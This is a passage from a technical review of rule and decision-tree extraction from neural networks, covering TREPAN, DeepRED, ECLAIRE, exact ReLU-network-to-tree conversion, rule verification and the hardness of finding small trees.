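By this count, TREPAN's trees are smaller than C4.5's only on protein coding, and on promoters they are twice as large. Even counting symbols may understate how hard the trees are to read. One voting tree in Craven's thesis starts with a manageable test of whether a representative took at least three of six positions, such as supporting the budget resolution or opposing aid to El Salvador. A protein-coding tree in the thesis has only two internal nodes, but one requires at least 11 of 13 conditions and the other at least 14 of 28. Expressing the second test as plain if-then rules would take about 40 million rules.

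### Which parts of the algorithm matter

For the thesis, Craven increased the minimum sample to 10,000 cases per node and added two harder problems. One was NETtalk, reduced to predicting the stress of each letter. The other was diagnosing faults on telephone lines, where TREPAN extracted trees from ensembles of twenty networks with more than 10,000 weights and biases in total. Fidelity on the six problems ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. Craven then removed or simplified one component of TREPAN at a time and compared the fidelity of trees with the same number of nodes.

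| Change to TREPAN | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Single-feature splits only | Lower on most problems, especially promoters |
| Feature distributions estimated once, not again at lower nodes | Almost none |
| All feature values equally likely in queries | Much lower on heart, NETtalk and telephone |
| No queries beyond the training examples | Lower on heart, NETtalk and promoters; little change on protein coding and voting; higher on telephone |
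| Tree grown one whole level at a time | Almost none |

On promoters, a tree with a single m-of-n split had higher fidelity than much larger trees with single-feature splits, although this comparison again measures size in nodes, not conditions. Expanding the best node first did not improve fidelity, so its main benefit is finer control over tree size. Queries helped on three of the six problems. They made little difference on protein coding, probably because the 20,000 real examples were already enough. On the telephone problem, queries lowered fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%.

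### Predicting exchange rates

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained to predict the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. They had trained it without rule extraction in mind. The network had 69 inputs, and its output was a number, the predicted return, which Craven reduced to a predicted rise or fall.

On 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time, TREPAN's tree 60.6%, and C4.5's tree 52.8%. Predicting that the previous day's movement would continue was also correct 52.8% of the time. The test period was too short for any of these differences to be significant at the 5% level. TREPAN's tree had five internal nodes and 14 conditions, while C4.5's had 103 of each.

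But fidelity was disappointing. It reached almost 80% with the first node and barely improved after that. Still, trading on the tree's predictions would have produced nearly the same gains and losses as trading on the network's. Craven attributes the low fidelity to the network's predictions clustering around zero, where a tiny change in output can turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The tree captures the large movements, which matter most for profit, but misses many of these small reversals. Craven found a similar pattern in an elevator-control network, where the tree mostly disagreed with the network when the two possible actions had nearly equal value. Because fidelity counts all disagreements equally, a figure of 80% doesn't show whether a tree fails in close cases or in important ones.

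### Queries unlike any real input

The telephone result points to TREPAN's main weakness. TREPAN draws each feature independently, so a query can combine values that never occur together. Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants are under 22 and 30% have worked for more than twenty years. Independent draws would give both properties to 6% of queries, although no applicant has both. With ten separate pairs of features like this, 46% of queries would contain at least one impossible combination.

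Training does not directly constrain a network's outputs for such inputs, so they can be close to arbitrary. TREPAN still uses these outputs to score splits and pick the next node, so a small tree may use some of its few splits to reproduce behaviour that no real applicant would trigger. Craven attributes the lower fidelity on the telephone problem to dependencies among its features, which TREPAN's simple model of the data does not represent.

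TREPAN can partly correct for this by re-estimating the feature distributions at lower nodes from the training examples that reach them, if these distributions differ significantly from those higher up. After a split on age, for example, it would estimate the distribution of work experience at the node for applicants under 22 from those applicants only. This does not help with dependencies between features that the path to the node does not test, and it made almost no difference in Craven's comparison.

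A simpler solution is to query the network with real inputs whose correct labels are unknown. Craven suggests uncharacterised DNA sequences and saved sensor readings from a robot. A lender could use applications it had refused, even though it will never learn whether those people would have repaid. Where real inputs are scarce, Craven proposes a Bayesian network, a model that represents dependencies between features explicitly. For methods that require two models to agree exactly, a recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), similarly suggests requiring agreement only on plausible inputs, such as those close to the data.

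The same difficulty arises in model theft, where an attacker queries a commercial model over the internet and trains a copy on its answers. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) reports that artificially generated queries often stray from the original data, and the copy then generalises less well. It also reports that inputs on which the model is highly uncertain reveal more about the boundary between classes, even when they are unrealistic. Such inputs are more useful for a copy that is itself a large network than for a tree with fifteen splits, which has little room for detail that does not matter for real cases. Unrealistic queries may still be appropriate for an engineer who wants to know how a safety-critical network behaves on inputs it has never received.

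### Later algorithms

Craven names three limitations of TREPAN. It cannot describe a network's real-valued outputs, it sometimes fails to find a tree that is both small and faithful, and it has no strong guarantee of how much computation a given level of fidelity will require. Later researchers have mostly changed the form of the tree or the way of drawing queries.

*Decision tree extraction from trained neural networks* (Dancey, McLean and Bandar, 2004) introduced ExTree, which extracts an ordinary decision tree without m-of-n splits. *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, Bandar and McLean, 2007) instead used a logistic regression at each leaf, which applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the features. One such leaf can represent a slanted boundary that would otherwise take many axis-aligned splits to approximate, but the reader then has to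 interpret weights again.

*X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) adapted TREPAN to networks whose connections can skip layers and to numerical targets divided into several classes, such as body-fat percentages sorted into four groups from "toned" to "obese". On the body-fat problem, X-TREPAN classified 96.8% of the test cases correctly and TREPAN 92.1%, a difference of three people out of 63. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the comparison used the version of TREPAN without m-of-n splits and Karim and Zhou report no separate fidelity figures.

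Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, changed how the queries are drawn. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as several overlapping groups, each with its own bell curve for every feature. At a node whose path restricts each feature *i* to the range from s_i to t_i, the algorithm picks group *j* with probability proportional to

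φ_j × Π_i [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)]

where φ_j is the group's overall share, μ_ji and σ_ji are the mean and standard deviation of feature *i* in that group, and Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a point. The product is the fraction of the group that satisfies the path. The algorithm then draws every feature from the chosen group's curves, cut off at the limits.

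Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to a young group with a mean income of 20,000 and half to an older group with a mean of 50,000, and both standard deviations are 10,000. Only 2.3% of the young group reaches a node for incomes above 40,000, compared with 84.1% of the older group. About 97% of the queries at that node therefore come from the older group and match its ages as well as its incomes. If TREPAN relied on the overall distribution of ages, half of its queries there would describe young people. The mixture only partly solves the problem, because features remain independent within each group. A shorter workshop paper by the same researchers, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), lists more expressive input distributions as future work.

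Bastani and colleagues mainly compared their method with CART, trained on the network's labels for the original examples, and with "born-again" trees, which Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996. Born-again trees draw inputs from the whole distribution and discard those that do not reach the node. If only one input in 32 reaches it, 1,000 usable queries take about 32,000 draws. Like TREPAN before it, Bastani and colleagues' method avoids discarding inputs by sampling only those that meet the conditions on the path to the node.

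For neural networks trained on three medical datasets, Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, which reaches 1 when the tree and the network agree on every case. Their trees scored 0.956 on breast cancer (against 0.949 for CART), 0.997 on dermatology (against 0.964) and 0.842 on prostate cancer (against 0.820). These gains are consistent but mostly small. The trees could also help diagnose a faulty model. In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained ten networks to identify the origin of wines, and five performed much worse than the others. A test on chlorides appeared in the trees from the poor networks but in none of those from the good ones.

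Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough queries per node, the extracted tree almost always agrees with the tree that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. The theorem addresses only sampling error, so the greedy tree may still match the network poorly. It also applies to inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, not to real inputs.

Sampling error can still be large in practice, because a small change in the queries may change a split and everything below it. When Bastani and colleagues used 2,000 samples to repeatedly extract trees from one random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes had the same test. With 20,000 samples, the average rose to 67%, compared with 25% for born-again trees. *Approximation Trees* (2018) also reports much more stable trees after raising the limit on artificial samples, which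 went as high as a million per node. With fewer queries, two analysts who apply the same algorithm to the same model may get different trees.

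## How are rules carried through many layers?

A rule about hidden units means little to most readers, so a decompositional method for a deep network has to work back from the last hidden layer to the inputs. The main methods build on CRED, which Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. CRED learns trees from hidden activations instead of analysing weights, so units do not have to be either on or off.

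CRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every hidden unit. C4.5 then learns a tree that predicts the network's output from these activations. One path in the tree might give the rule that an input belongs to class 1 if h1 ≤ 0.6 and h2 > 0.5, where h1 and h2 are the activations of two hidden units. CRED then labels every training example by whether h2 exceeds 0.5, and C4.5 learns a tree that predicts this label from the input features. CRED repeats this step for h1 ≤ 0.6. If three paths lead to h2 > 0.5 and two lead to h1 ≤ 0.6, CRED combines each of the three with each of the two, which gives six rules for class 1 that use only input features.

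*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended this procedure to any number of hidden layers. It first builds a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, it builds another tree over the layer below, and it repeats this step until the conditions refer to inputs. It then merges the resulting rule sets one layer at a time. After each merge, it deletes redundant conditions and any rule that no input can satisfy, such as one that requires a feature to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2.

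### How substitution multiplies rules

Suppose a rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and four rules over the layer below lead to each condition. DeepRED can replace each condition in four ways, which gives 4³ = 64 rules. If each replacement contains two conditions, each of the 64 rules has six conditions. If four rules again lead to each condition, the next substitution turns each of these 64 rules into 4⁶ = 4,096 rules.

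| Hidden layers in the network | Rules over the inputs | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 12 |
| 3 | 4.4 trillion | 24 |

With *k* hidden layers, a single rule at the top expands into 4^(3(2^k − 1)) rules. Real counts are lower because many combinations contradict themselves. Even so, Zilke reports in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, the thesis behind DeepRED, that many networks with only two hidden layers produced too many intermediate rules to process.

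Errors can also accumulate, since each tree only approximates the condition it replaces. If each tree is correct 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the trees for the three conditions in the example are all correct only 91% of the time.

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five small networks, with limits of 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory per run. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded one of these limits. The network with the most inputs distinguished images of one handwritten digit from others, using 784 pixels but only 15 hidden units. Only 4 of its 21 runs finished, and only after the researchers removed the least important pixels.

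Using the hidden layers helps most when the network has already divided a hard problem into easy steps. Zilke hand-built a network that detects whether an odd number of its eight yes/no inputs are on. It compares the inputs in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on. C4.5, trained on the network's outputs alone, never did better than chance on new inputs. DeepRED, given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, reproduced the network perfectly with 128 rules of eight conditions each. It needed examples of every possible combination within each pair, but not of all eight inputs.

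Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and DeepRED's results on them were mixed. It did better than C4.5 on an artificial problem that involved comparing features with one another, which axis-aligned splits represent poorly. It did clearly worse than C4.5 on a similar problem that suited decision trees.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) introduced REM-D, a faster version for breast cancer data. It uses C5.0 instead of its less efficient predecessor, C4.5, and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. But it still replaces one condition at a time and combines all the alternatives, so its worst-case running time remains exponential.

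### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this growth with an algorithm called ECLAIRE, which never translates one hidden layer into another. It works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the network, and record the activations in every hidden layer and the class that the network predicts.
2. For each hidden layer separately, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict this class from the layer's activations.
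3. Take the whole premise of each rule, meaning all its conditions together, and label every training input by whether the premise holds.
4. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict this label from the input features. Keep the rules that conclude "true", and give them the class of the original rule.
5. Pool the rules from all the layers. For a new input, the rules that fire vote on the class. If none fires, ECLAIRE assigns a default class.

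The three-condition rule from the earlier example has only one premise. If four rules over the inputs lead to that premise, ECLAIRE produces 4 rules where DeepRED produces 64. Each additional layer adds to the number of rules instead of multiplying it. A network with three hidden layers and ten such rules per layer would yield 120 rules (3 × 10 × 4).

The running time is polynomial for a similar reason. A tree learned from *N* examples has at most *N* leaves, so each layer yields at most *N* rules, and ECLAIRE learns one more tree for each rule. C5.0 takes time proportional to N²m to learn a tree from *m* features. With *d* hidden layers and at most *m* units or features per layer, the total is O(dN³m). This limit grows linearly with width but increases eightfold when the number of examples doubles. The layers do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel.

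The drawback of this efficiency is that ECLAIRE's rules do not show how one layer computes the next. The tree learner uses each layer only as another set of features for predicting the same answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this to how a random forest trains its trees on different versions of the data.

### Tests on six tasks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0. They also included PedC5.0, a pedagogical baseline that trains C5.0 on the network's labels for the training examples. They used fivefold cross-validation and stopped any experiment that took more than six hours on a 2016 laptop.

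| Task | Examples | Features | Units in each hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: do two of ten features fall in different halves of their range? | 1,000 | 10 | 64, 32, 16 |
| MB-ER: oestrogen-receptor status of breast tumours | 1,980 | 1,000 | 128, 16 |
| MB-HIST: tissue type of breast tumours | 1,695 | 1,004 | 128, 16 |
| MAGIC: gamma rays or background radiation | 19,020 | 10 | 64, 32, 16 |
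| MiniBooNE: electron neutrinos or background events | 130,065 | 50 | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 |
| Letters: 26 capital letters | 20,000 | 16 | 128, 64 |

The next table gives the average fidelity in per cent.

| Task | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| MB-ER | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| MB-HIST | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| MAGIC | 85.4 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
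| MiniBooNE | 94.1 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 94.6 |
| Letters | 60.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 55.7 |

The number of rules follows, with the average number of conditions per rule in brackets.

| Task | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 (0) | 9,150 (4.8) | 3,337 (4.5) | 87 (3.0) |
| MB-ER | 22 (3.3) | 4,141 (5.5) | 1,573 (5.4) | 48 (2.8) |
| MB-HIST | 13 (2.8) | 599 (7.8) | 71 (5.0) | 30 (2.5) |
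| MAGIC | 58 (3.6) | 5,143 (5.4) | 3,617 (5.4) | 396 (3.8) |
| MiniBooNE | 151 (6.0) | 263 (4.4) | 1,183 (5.2) | 1,485 (5.8) |
| Letters | 468 (7.5) | 16,203 (10.1) | 13,144 (10.1) | 1,219 (5.4) |

The last table shows the time in seconds and the memory in gigabytes.

| Task | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.2 s, 0.3 GB | 391 s, 20.4 GB | 116 s, 0.8 GB | 4 s, 0.5 GB |
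| MB-ER | 21 s, 1.7 GB | 329 s, 13.3 GB | 155 s, 7.3 GB | 61 s, 9.5 GB |
| MB-HIST | 17 s, 0.3 GB | 523 s, 1.8 GB | 129 s, 11.7 GB | 54 s, 4.8 GB |
| MAGIC | 3 s, 0.9 GB | 708 s, 11.7 GB | 356 s, 8.5 GB | 58 s, 1.3 GB |
| MiniBooNE | 87 s, 17.6 GB | 3,983 s, 22.4 GB | 2,981 s, 20.0 GB | 2,931 s, 3.6 GB |
| Letters | 5 s, 1.5 GB | 2,849 s, 46.1 GB | 1,577 s, 37.9 GB | 473 s, 2.8 GB |

ECLAIRE matched or exceeded the fidelity of DeepRED and REM-D on every task and produced far fewer rules on all but MiniBooNE. Its output was also more stable. On XOR, the standard deviation of the number of rules across the five folds was 16 for ECLAIRE and about 16,000 for DeepRED, which is more than DeepRED's average number of rules. ECLAIRE's XOR rules rarely used the eight irrelevant features, whereas many of the rules from DeepRED and REM-D did.

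The time limit explains part of the difference. All four methods set a minimum number of examples that a tree node needs before it can split. On the two breast cancer tasks, DeepRED and REM-D ran with minimums as low as ECLAIRE's. On the other four, they finished in time only with high minimums, such as 700 examples on MAGIC, where ECLAIRE used 50. On Letters, their minimum was 30% of all the examples, which is far too many for a tree that has to separate 26 letters, and their fidelity was close to chance. The comparison shows which method is practical on a laptop, but not how faithful DeepRED's rules would be with unlimited time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the minimums by performance on the test data, so the fidelity figures are probably somewhat too high for all the methods.

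### How much do the hidden layers add?

PedC5.0 ignores the hidden layers, so comparing its results with ECLAIRE's indicates how much ECLAIRE gains from using them. The gain is 38 percentage points on XOR, where neither of the two relevant features is informative on its own. C5.0 therefore found no useful first split and returned a single rule with no conditions, whereas ECLAIRE could use the hidden layers, which had already combined the two features.

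On the other five tasks, the difference ranges from a gain of 2.0 points on MAGIC to a loss of 4.6 on Letters. The gains also require more rules, about seven times as many on MAGIC and ten times as many on MiniBooNE, where fidelity rises by only half a point. On MB-HIST, the methods score almost the same. None is very informative, because one tumour type accounts for 91.3% of the cases and always predicting it would be more accurate than any of the four extracted rule sets.

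Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that ECLAIRE does poorly on Letters because each premise holds for few examples when there are many classes, which makes it hard for C5.0 to learn. When they replaced C5.0 with CART, the pedagogical baseline's fidelity rose from 60.3% to 85.2%, with 1,094 rules, and ECLAIRE's rose to 85.3%, with 3,706 rules. Changing the tree learner therefore improved the baseline's fidelity by about 25 points, while adding the hidden layers made almost no difference. ECLAIRE reached 88.8% when it also used the input features as an extra layer, but with 4,800 rules.

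An experiment on MiniBooNE also suggests that the layers contain much of the same information. Using only every third hidden layer reduced fidelity only slightly and halved both the running time and the number of rules. However, PedC5.0 is a fairly weak baseline because, unlike TREPAN, it queries the network only on the training examples. A pedagogical method that makes more queries might reduce ECLAIRE's remaining advantage.

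### Two methods from 2026

In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) avoid the growth in rules by leaving out substitution. Their method learns rules layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but keeps them as a logic program, a set of rules that a solver chains together to reach an answer. In the earlier example with two hidden layers, the program would contain 109 rules instead of 262,144, with 1 for the output, 12 for the conditions on the second hidden layer and 96 for those on the first. Trieu and Son state that the program's size grows linearly with the network's. But the reader has to follow conditions such as "unit 1 in layer 1 is at most 0.22", and they acknowledge that large programs may be hard to inspect.

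They give a rule count only for a worked example, in which a network with two inputs and six hidden units becomes six rules. Their experiments used two artificial datasets with ten features each. On the first, ECLAIRE's XOR task, the best program was 94.0% accurate and its network 96.3%. In the second, the class depended on three features, and the programs were 81% to 83% accurate, while the networks were 90% to 92% accurate.

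Trieu and Son compare their 94.0% accuracy with ECLAIRE's published 91.8%, but their network had one hidden layer and ECLAIRE's had three. They also ran both methods on the same networks, and their programs were more accurate on average. These tests do not measure how well their method works on deeper networks. Trieu and Son also define fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, not by counting how often the two agree. With two classes, accuracies of 94.0% and 96.3% are compatible with any agreement rate from 90.3% to 97.7%.

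*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules to run on small, low-power chips. It first uses distillation to train a new network whose units have adjustable activation curves, called Bernstein polynomials. The bends in each curve, together with a regular grid, divide the unit's range into intervals. Each condition in a rule requires the weighted sum of a unit in the first hidden layer to lie within one of these intervals. The algorithm combines a few conditions into each rule, keeps rules that cover many examples of mostly one class, and uses a shallow CART tree for inputs that no rule covers.

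On MAGIC, Bern2Edge produced 44 rules with an accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 396 rules and 84.6% for ECLAIRE. The rule counts are not directly comparable, because each Bern2Edge condition can use a weighted sum of three features, whereas each ECLAIRE condition compares one feature with a threshold. Bern2Edge's fallback tree also adds as many as 16 leaves to its 44 rules. The two methods extracted their rules from different networks. Gamal El-Din and colleagues also report higher fidelity for Bern2Edge, 91.8% against 89.4%, but their figure for ECLAIRE matches its result on MB-HIST, and its published fidelity on MAGIC is 87.4%.

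They also extracted between 29 and 85 rules from networks trained on Adult, a census dataset with 14 features. Together with the fallback tree, the rules were 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the networks. Every condition refers to the first hidden layer, so the method doesn't have to carry rules through the later layers. Those layers affect the rules only through the classes the network predicts.

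### The size of the networks

All these networks are small compared with large image and language networks, which have millions or billions of weights and biases. DeepRED's digit network has about 7,900, the largest network in Trieu and Son's XOR tests has about 1,500, and the networks Bern2Edge extracted rules from have at most a few thousand. ECLAIRE's largest network has about 131,000, but nearly all of them connect the 1,004 gene measurements to the first hidden layer.

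The deepest network trained in these experiments, for MiniBooNE, has five hidden layers, 248 hidden units and about 17,500 weights and biases. ECLAIRE took 49 minutes to extract rules from it. The rules contain about 8,600 conditions in total, roughly half the number of weights and biases.

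## Can a tree match a network exactly, and how hard is the small tree to find?

ECLAIRE's rules for the MiniBooNE network still disagree with it on about 5% of inputs. For the many networks that use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, a short program can write down a tree that never disagrees with the network. A ReLU's transfer function is max(0, t), where t is the unit's total input. If t is positive, the unit is on and outputs t. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For a given combination of on and off units, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one linear piece for each combination that some input can produce.

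### Writing out the tree

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, uses this property to convert a network into an equivalent tree that tests the hidden units one after another. Suppose a lender's network takes an income x and a debt d, both in units of 10,000, and has two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x − d − 1)

h2 = max(0, d − 2)

The lender approves a loan when the output, h1 − 2h2 − 1, is above zero. The two units allow four combinations.

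| h1 | h2 | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 | Refuse |
| Off | On | 3 − 2d | Refuse, because d is above 2 |
| On | Off | x − d − 2 | Approve if x − d > 2 |
| On | On | x − 3d + 2 | Approve if x − 3d > −2 |

The root of the tree tests whether h1 is on, which means x − d > 1. If h1 is off, the tree refuses immediately. If it is on, the tree tests whether d > 2 and then applies the condition from the last column. An applicant with an income of 80,000 and a debt of 30,000 passes the first two tests, and 8 − 9 = −1 is above −2, so the tree approves. The network also approves, since its output is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. The tree has four tests and five leaves, and it matches the network on every possible input. Three of its tests are oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

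In a deeper network, the units of the second hidden layer receive weighted sums of first-layer activations. By the time the tree reaches them, it has already settled which first-layer units are on, so these sums are again weighted sums of the inputs. If Ŵ_i holds the weights that lead directly from the inputs to layer *i* on a given path, the next layer's weights are

Ŵ_(i+1) = W_(i+1) D_i Ŵ_i

where W_(i+1) holds the network's own weights between the two layers, and D_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Biases fit into the same formula as weights on an extra input that always equals 1.

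*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a conversion algorithm for small control networks and proves it correct for fully connected networks with one output. Aytekin extends the argument to convolutional and recurrent networks, and to any transfer function. But a smooth function such as the logistic has infinitely many slopes, so an exact tree needs infinitely many branches for a single unit. Aytekin acknowledges that such a tree might not be useful.

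### How large the exact tree is

Each hidden unit adds a test to every path, which doubles the number of branches, so the tree for a network with *n* hidden units has up to 2^n linear pieces. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 filters alone would produce 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion.

Many of these branches contradict themselves, and deleting them changes nothing. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² from examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, of which only five were reachable:

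| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The tree's ranges are lopsided, so the network has not learned that x² is symmetric. The network's output follows a straight line for all x above 1, and at x = 5 it returns 14.5 instead of 25. In a second small example, a classifier with two inputs, Aytekin found leaves that no training example reached.

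In *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*, Montens (2026) examined how many leaves remain after pruning the trees for somewhat larger networks. With two inputs, the number grew roughly as the square of the number of hidden units, and with four inputs roughly as the fourth power. Depth made little difference. Geometry explains the pattern for a single hidden layer. With two inputs, each unit draws one line across the plane, and 50 lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 regions, far fewer than the 2^50 on/off combinations of 50 units. This limit helps only when there are few inputs. If a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, as is common with images, all the on/off combinations can occur.

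A tree can also be converted into a network. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee build networks from the derivatives of ReLU networks, which are constant within each linear region. They show that *M* hidden units can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. The full paper, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019), proves that these networks and oblique trees are equivalent classes of model. The network is compact because its branches share weights, and writing it as a tree removes this sharing.

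Exact equivalence therefore does not amount to an explanation. For a network with 784 pixels as inputs and one layer of 100 hidden units, a single path through the tree can contain 100 tests with 784 weights each. Following one image can then involve 78,400 weights, as many as in the network's entire first layer. The tree has perfect fidelity, but its reader still has to interpret the same weights, now repeated across a vast number of branches.

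### A simple function without a small tree

A simple function may need an enormous tree if each test looks at only one feature. One example is the majority of *n* yes/no inputs, where *n* is odd. A single unit can compute it with a weight of 1 on every input and a threshold of n/2. But the smallest axis-aligned tree has 2·C(n, (n+1)/2) leaves, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. That is 6 leaves for 3 inputs and 705,432 for 21.

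To see why, let *k* = (*n*+1)/2 and consider a leaf labelled "yes". The path to it must include at least *k* tests that came out as 1. Otherwise we could set all the untested inputs to 0 and reach the same leaf with a minority of ones. If an input has exactly *k* ones, its path must therefore test all of them, so two different inputs of this kind can't share a leaf. There are C(*n*, *k*) such inputs, and hence at least as many "yes" leaves. Swapping 0 and 1 gives the same minimum for "no" leaves. A tree that tests the inputs in order and stops once the majority is settled has exactly this many leaves, so the bound cannot be improved.

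One M-of-n rule, "at least 11 of 21", replaces all 705,432 leaves, and so does one oblique split. A large extracted tree may therefore reflect tests that do not suit the function rather than a complicated network. Approximating the function with a smaller tree saves many leaves but loses a lot of fidelity. A tree that takes the majority of only five of the 21 inputs has 20 leaves, but if all inputs are equally likely, it agrees with the full majority just 67% of the time.

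### Proving that a rule holds

If a user needs certainty about one rule rather than a whole tree, Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis, from 1993, can provide it. The method assigns each unit an interval that must contain its activation. It then assumes that the rule's conditions hold but its conclusion is false, and tightens the intervals forwards and backwards through the network, using linear programming at each layer. If an interval becomes empty, the assumption is impossible, so the rule is proved.

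Take the lender's network with two hidden units and the rule "if income is at least 80,000 and debt is at most 20,000, approve".

1. Assume that x ≥ 8 and d ≤ 2, but that the output is at most 0.
2. Going forwards, h1 must be at least 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, and h2 must be 0.
3. Going backwards, an output of at most 0 requires h1 ≤ 1 + 2h2, which is 1.
4. No number is both at least 5 and at most 1, so the rule holds for every such applicant.

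Such a proof is stronger than a fidelity score, which covers only the inputs in a test set. It also doesn't require units to be close to 0 or 1, as the weight-reading methods of the early 1990s did. But a failed proof does not show that a rule is false. For example, if two hidden units always have the same activation and the output is their difference, the output is always 0. Given only that each activation lies between 0 and 1, the analysis can only bound the output between −1 and 1. The method also needs candidate rules to check. To find one, you can start from a single training case and widen its conditions for as long as the proof succeeds.

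### Networks whose units are formulas

Another way to get an exact match is to train the network so that each unit computes a logical formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. This logic defines "not x" as 1 − x, "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" as min(1, x + y). A unit that limits its total to between 0 and 1 can compute these if its weights are −1, 0 or 1. With *p* positive and *q* negative weights, it computes an "and" if its bias is 1 − *p* and an "or" if its bias is *q*. For example, a unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 computes "x1 and x2 and not x3" when its bias is −1, and "x1 or x2 or not x3" when its bias is 1.

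With a bias of 0 and yes/no inputs, the same unit turns on when at least two of the three conditions hold, which is the majority function again. Leandro's method splits such a unit into smaller ones and keeps the formula that best approximates it, so the formula no longer matches the unit exactly.

Ordinary training does not produce whole-number weights, so Leandro compared three ways of forcing them, with ten runs each on six small datasets. Even the best method on each dataset had an average accuracy of only 60.0% to 71.4%. Leandro reports one formula that needed no approximation, for the third MONK's problem, whose cases are artificial robots described by six attributes, such as body shape and jacket colour. In effect, the formula puts a robot in the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue. This is correct for 97.2% of the 432 cases. Leandro attributes the errors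 to noisy labels, but in the original problem the noise affects only the training data. The true definition also includes any robot with a green jacket and a sword, and the 12 cases the formula gets wrong are the robots that qualify only for that reason. The formula therefore exactly matches a network that had learned most of the rule but not all of it.

Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of 22 features and has an accuracy of 85.0%. This conflicts with the main results, where all ten runs of the same method on that dataset scored 60.0%. Like NeuroRule, the approach describes a specially trained network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

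### The hardness of finding a small tree

Even if a small tree matches the network, an extraction method still has to find it. Computer scientists study this problem by assuming that some tree with *s* leaves computes an unknown function of *n* yes/no features. An algorithm must then find a tree of about that size that agrees with the function on nearly all inputs. It may receive only random examples, or it may also query the function on inputs it chooses, as TREPAN does.

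A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of famous search problems, none of which has a known fast algorithm. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Researchers have known since the 1980s that finding the smallest tree from random examples is NP-hard. Whether queries make the problem easy was an open question until Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that it remains NP-hard, even if the tree may be wrong on a small fixed share of inputs.

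Koch and colleagues start their proof from vertex cover, another NP-hard problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a graph that touches every edge. They define a function that takes a set of marked points and outputs 1 if those points are exactly the two ends of an edge. If *k* points cover a graph with *n* points and *m* edges, some tree with at most k + m + mn leaves computes this function. If every cover needs at least k′ points, every tree that computes the function has at least k′ + m leaves. The term mn is too large for these bounds to separate the two cases, so the proof uses a padded version of the function, where ℓ sets the amount of padding. The upper bound becomes (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn, and the lower bound becomes (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m).

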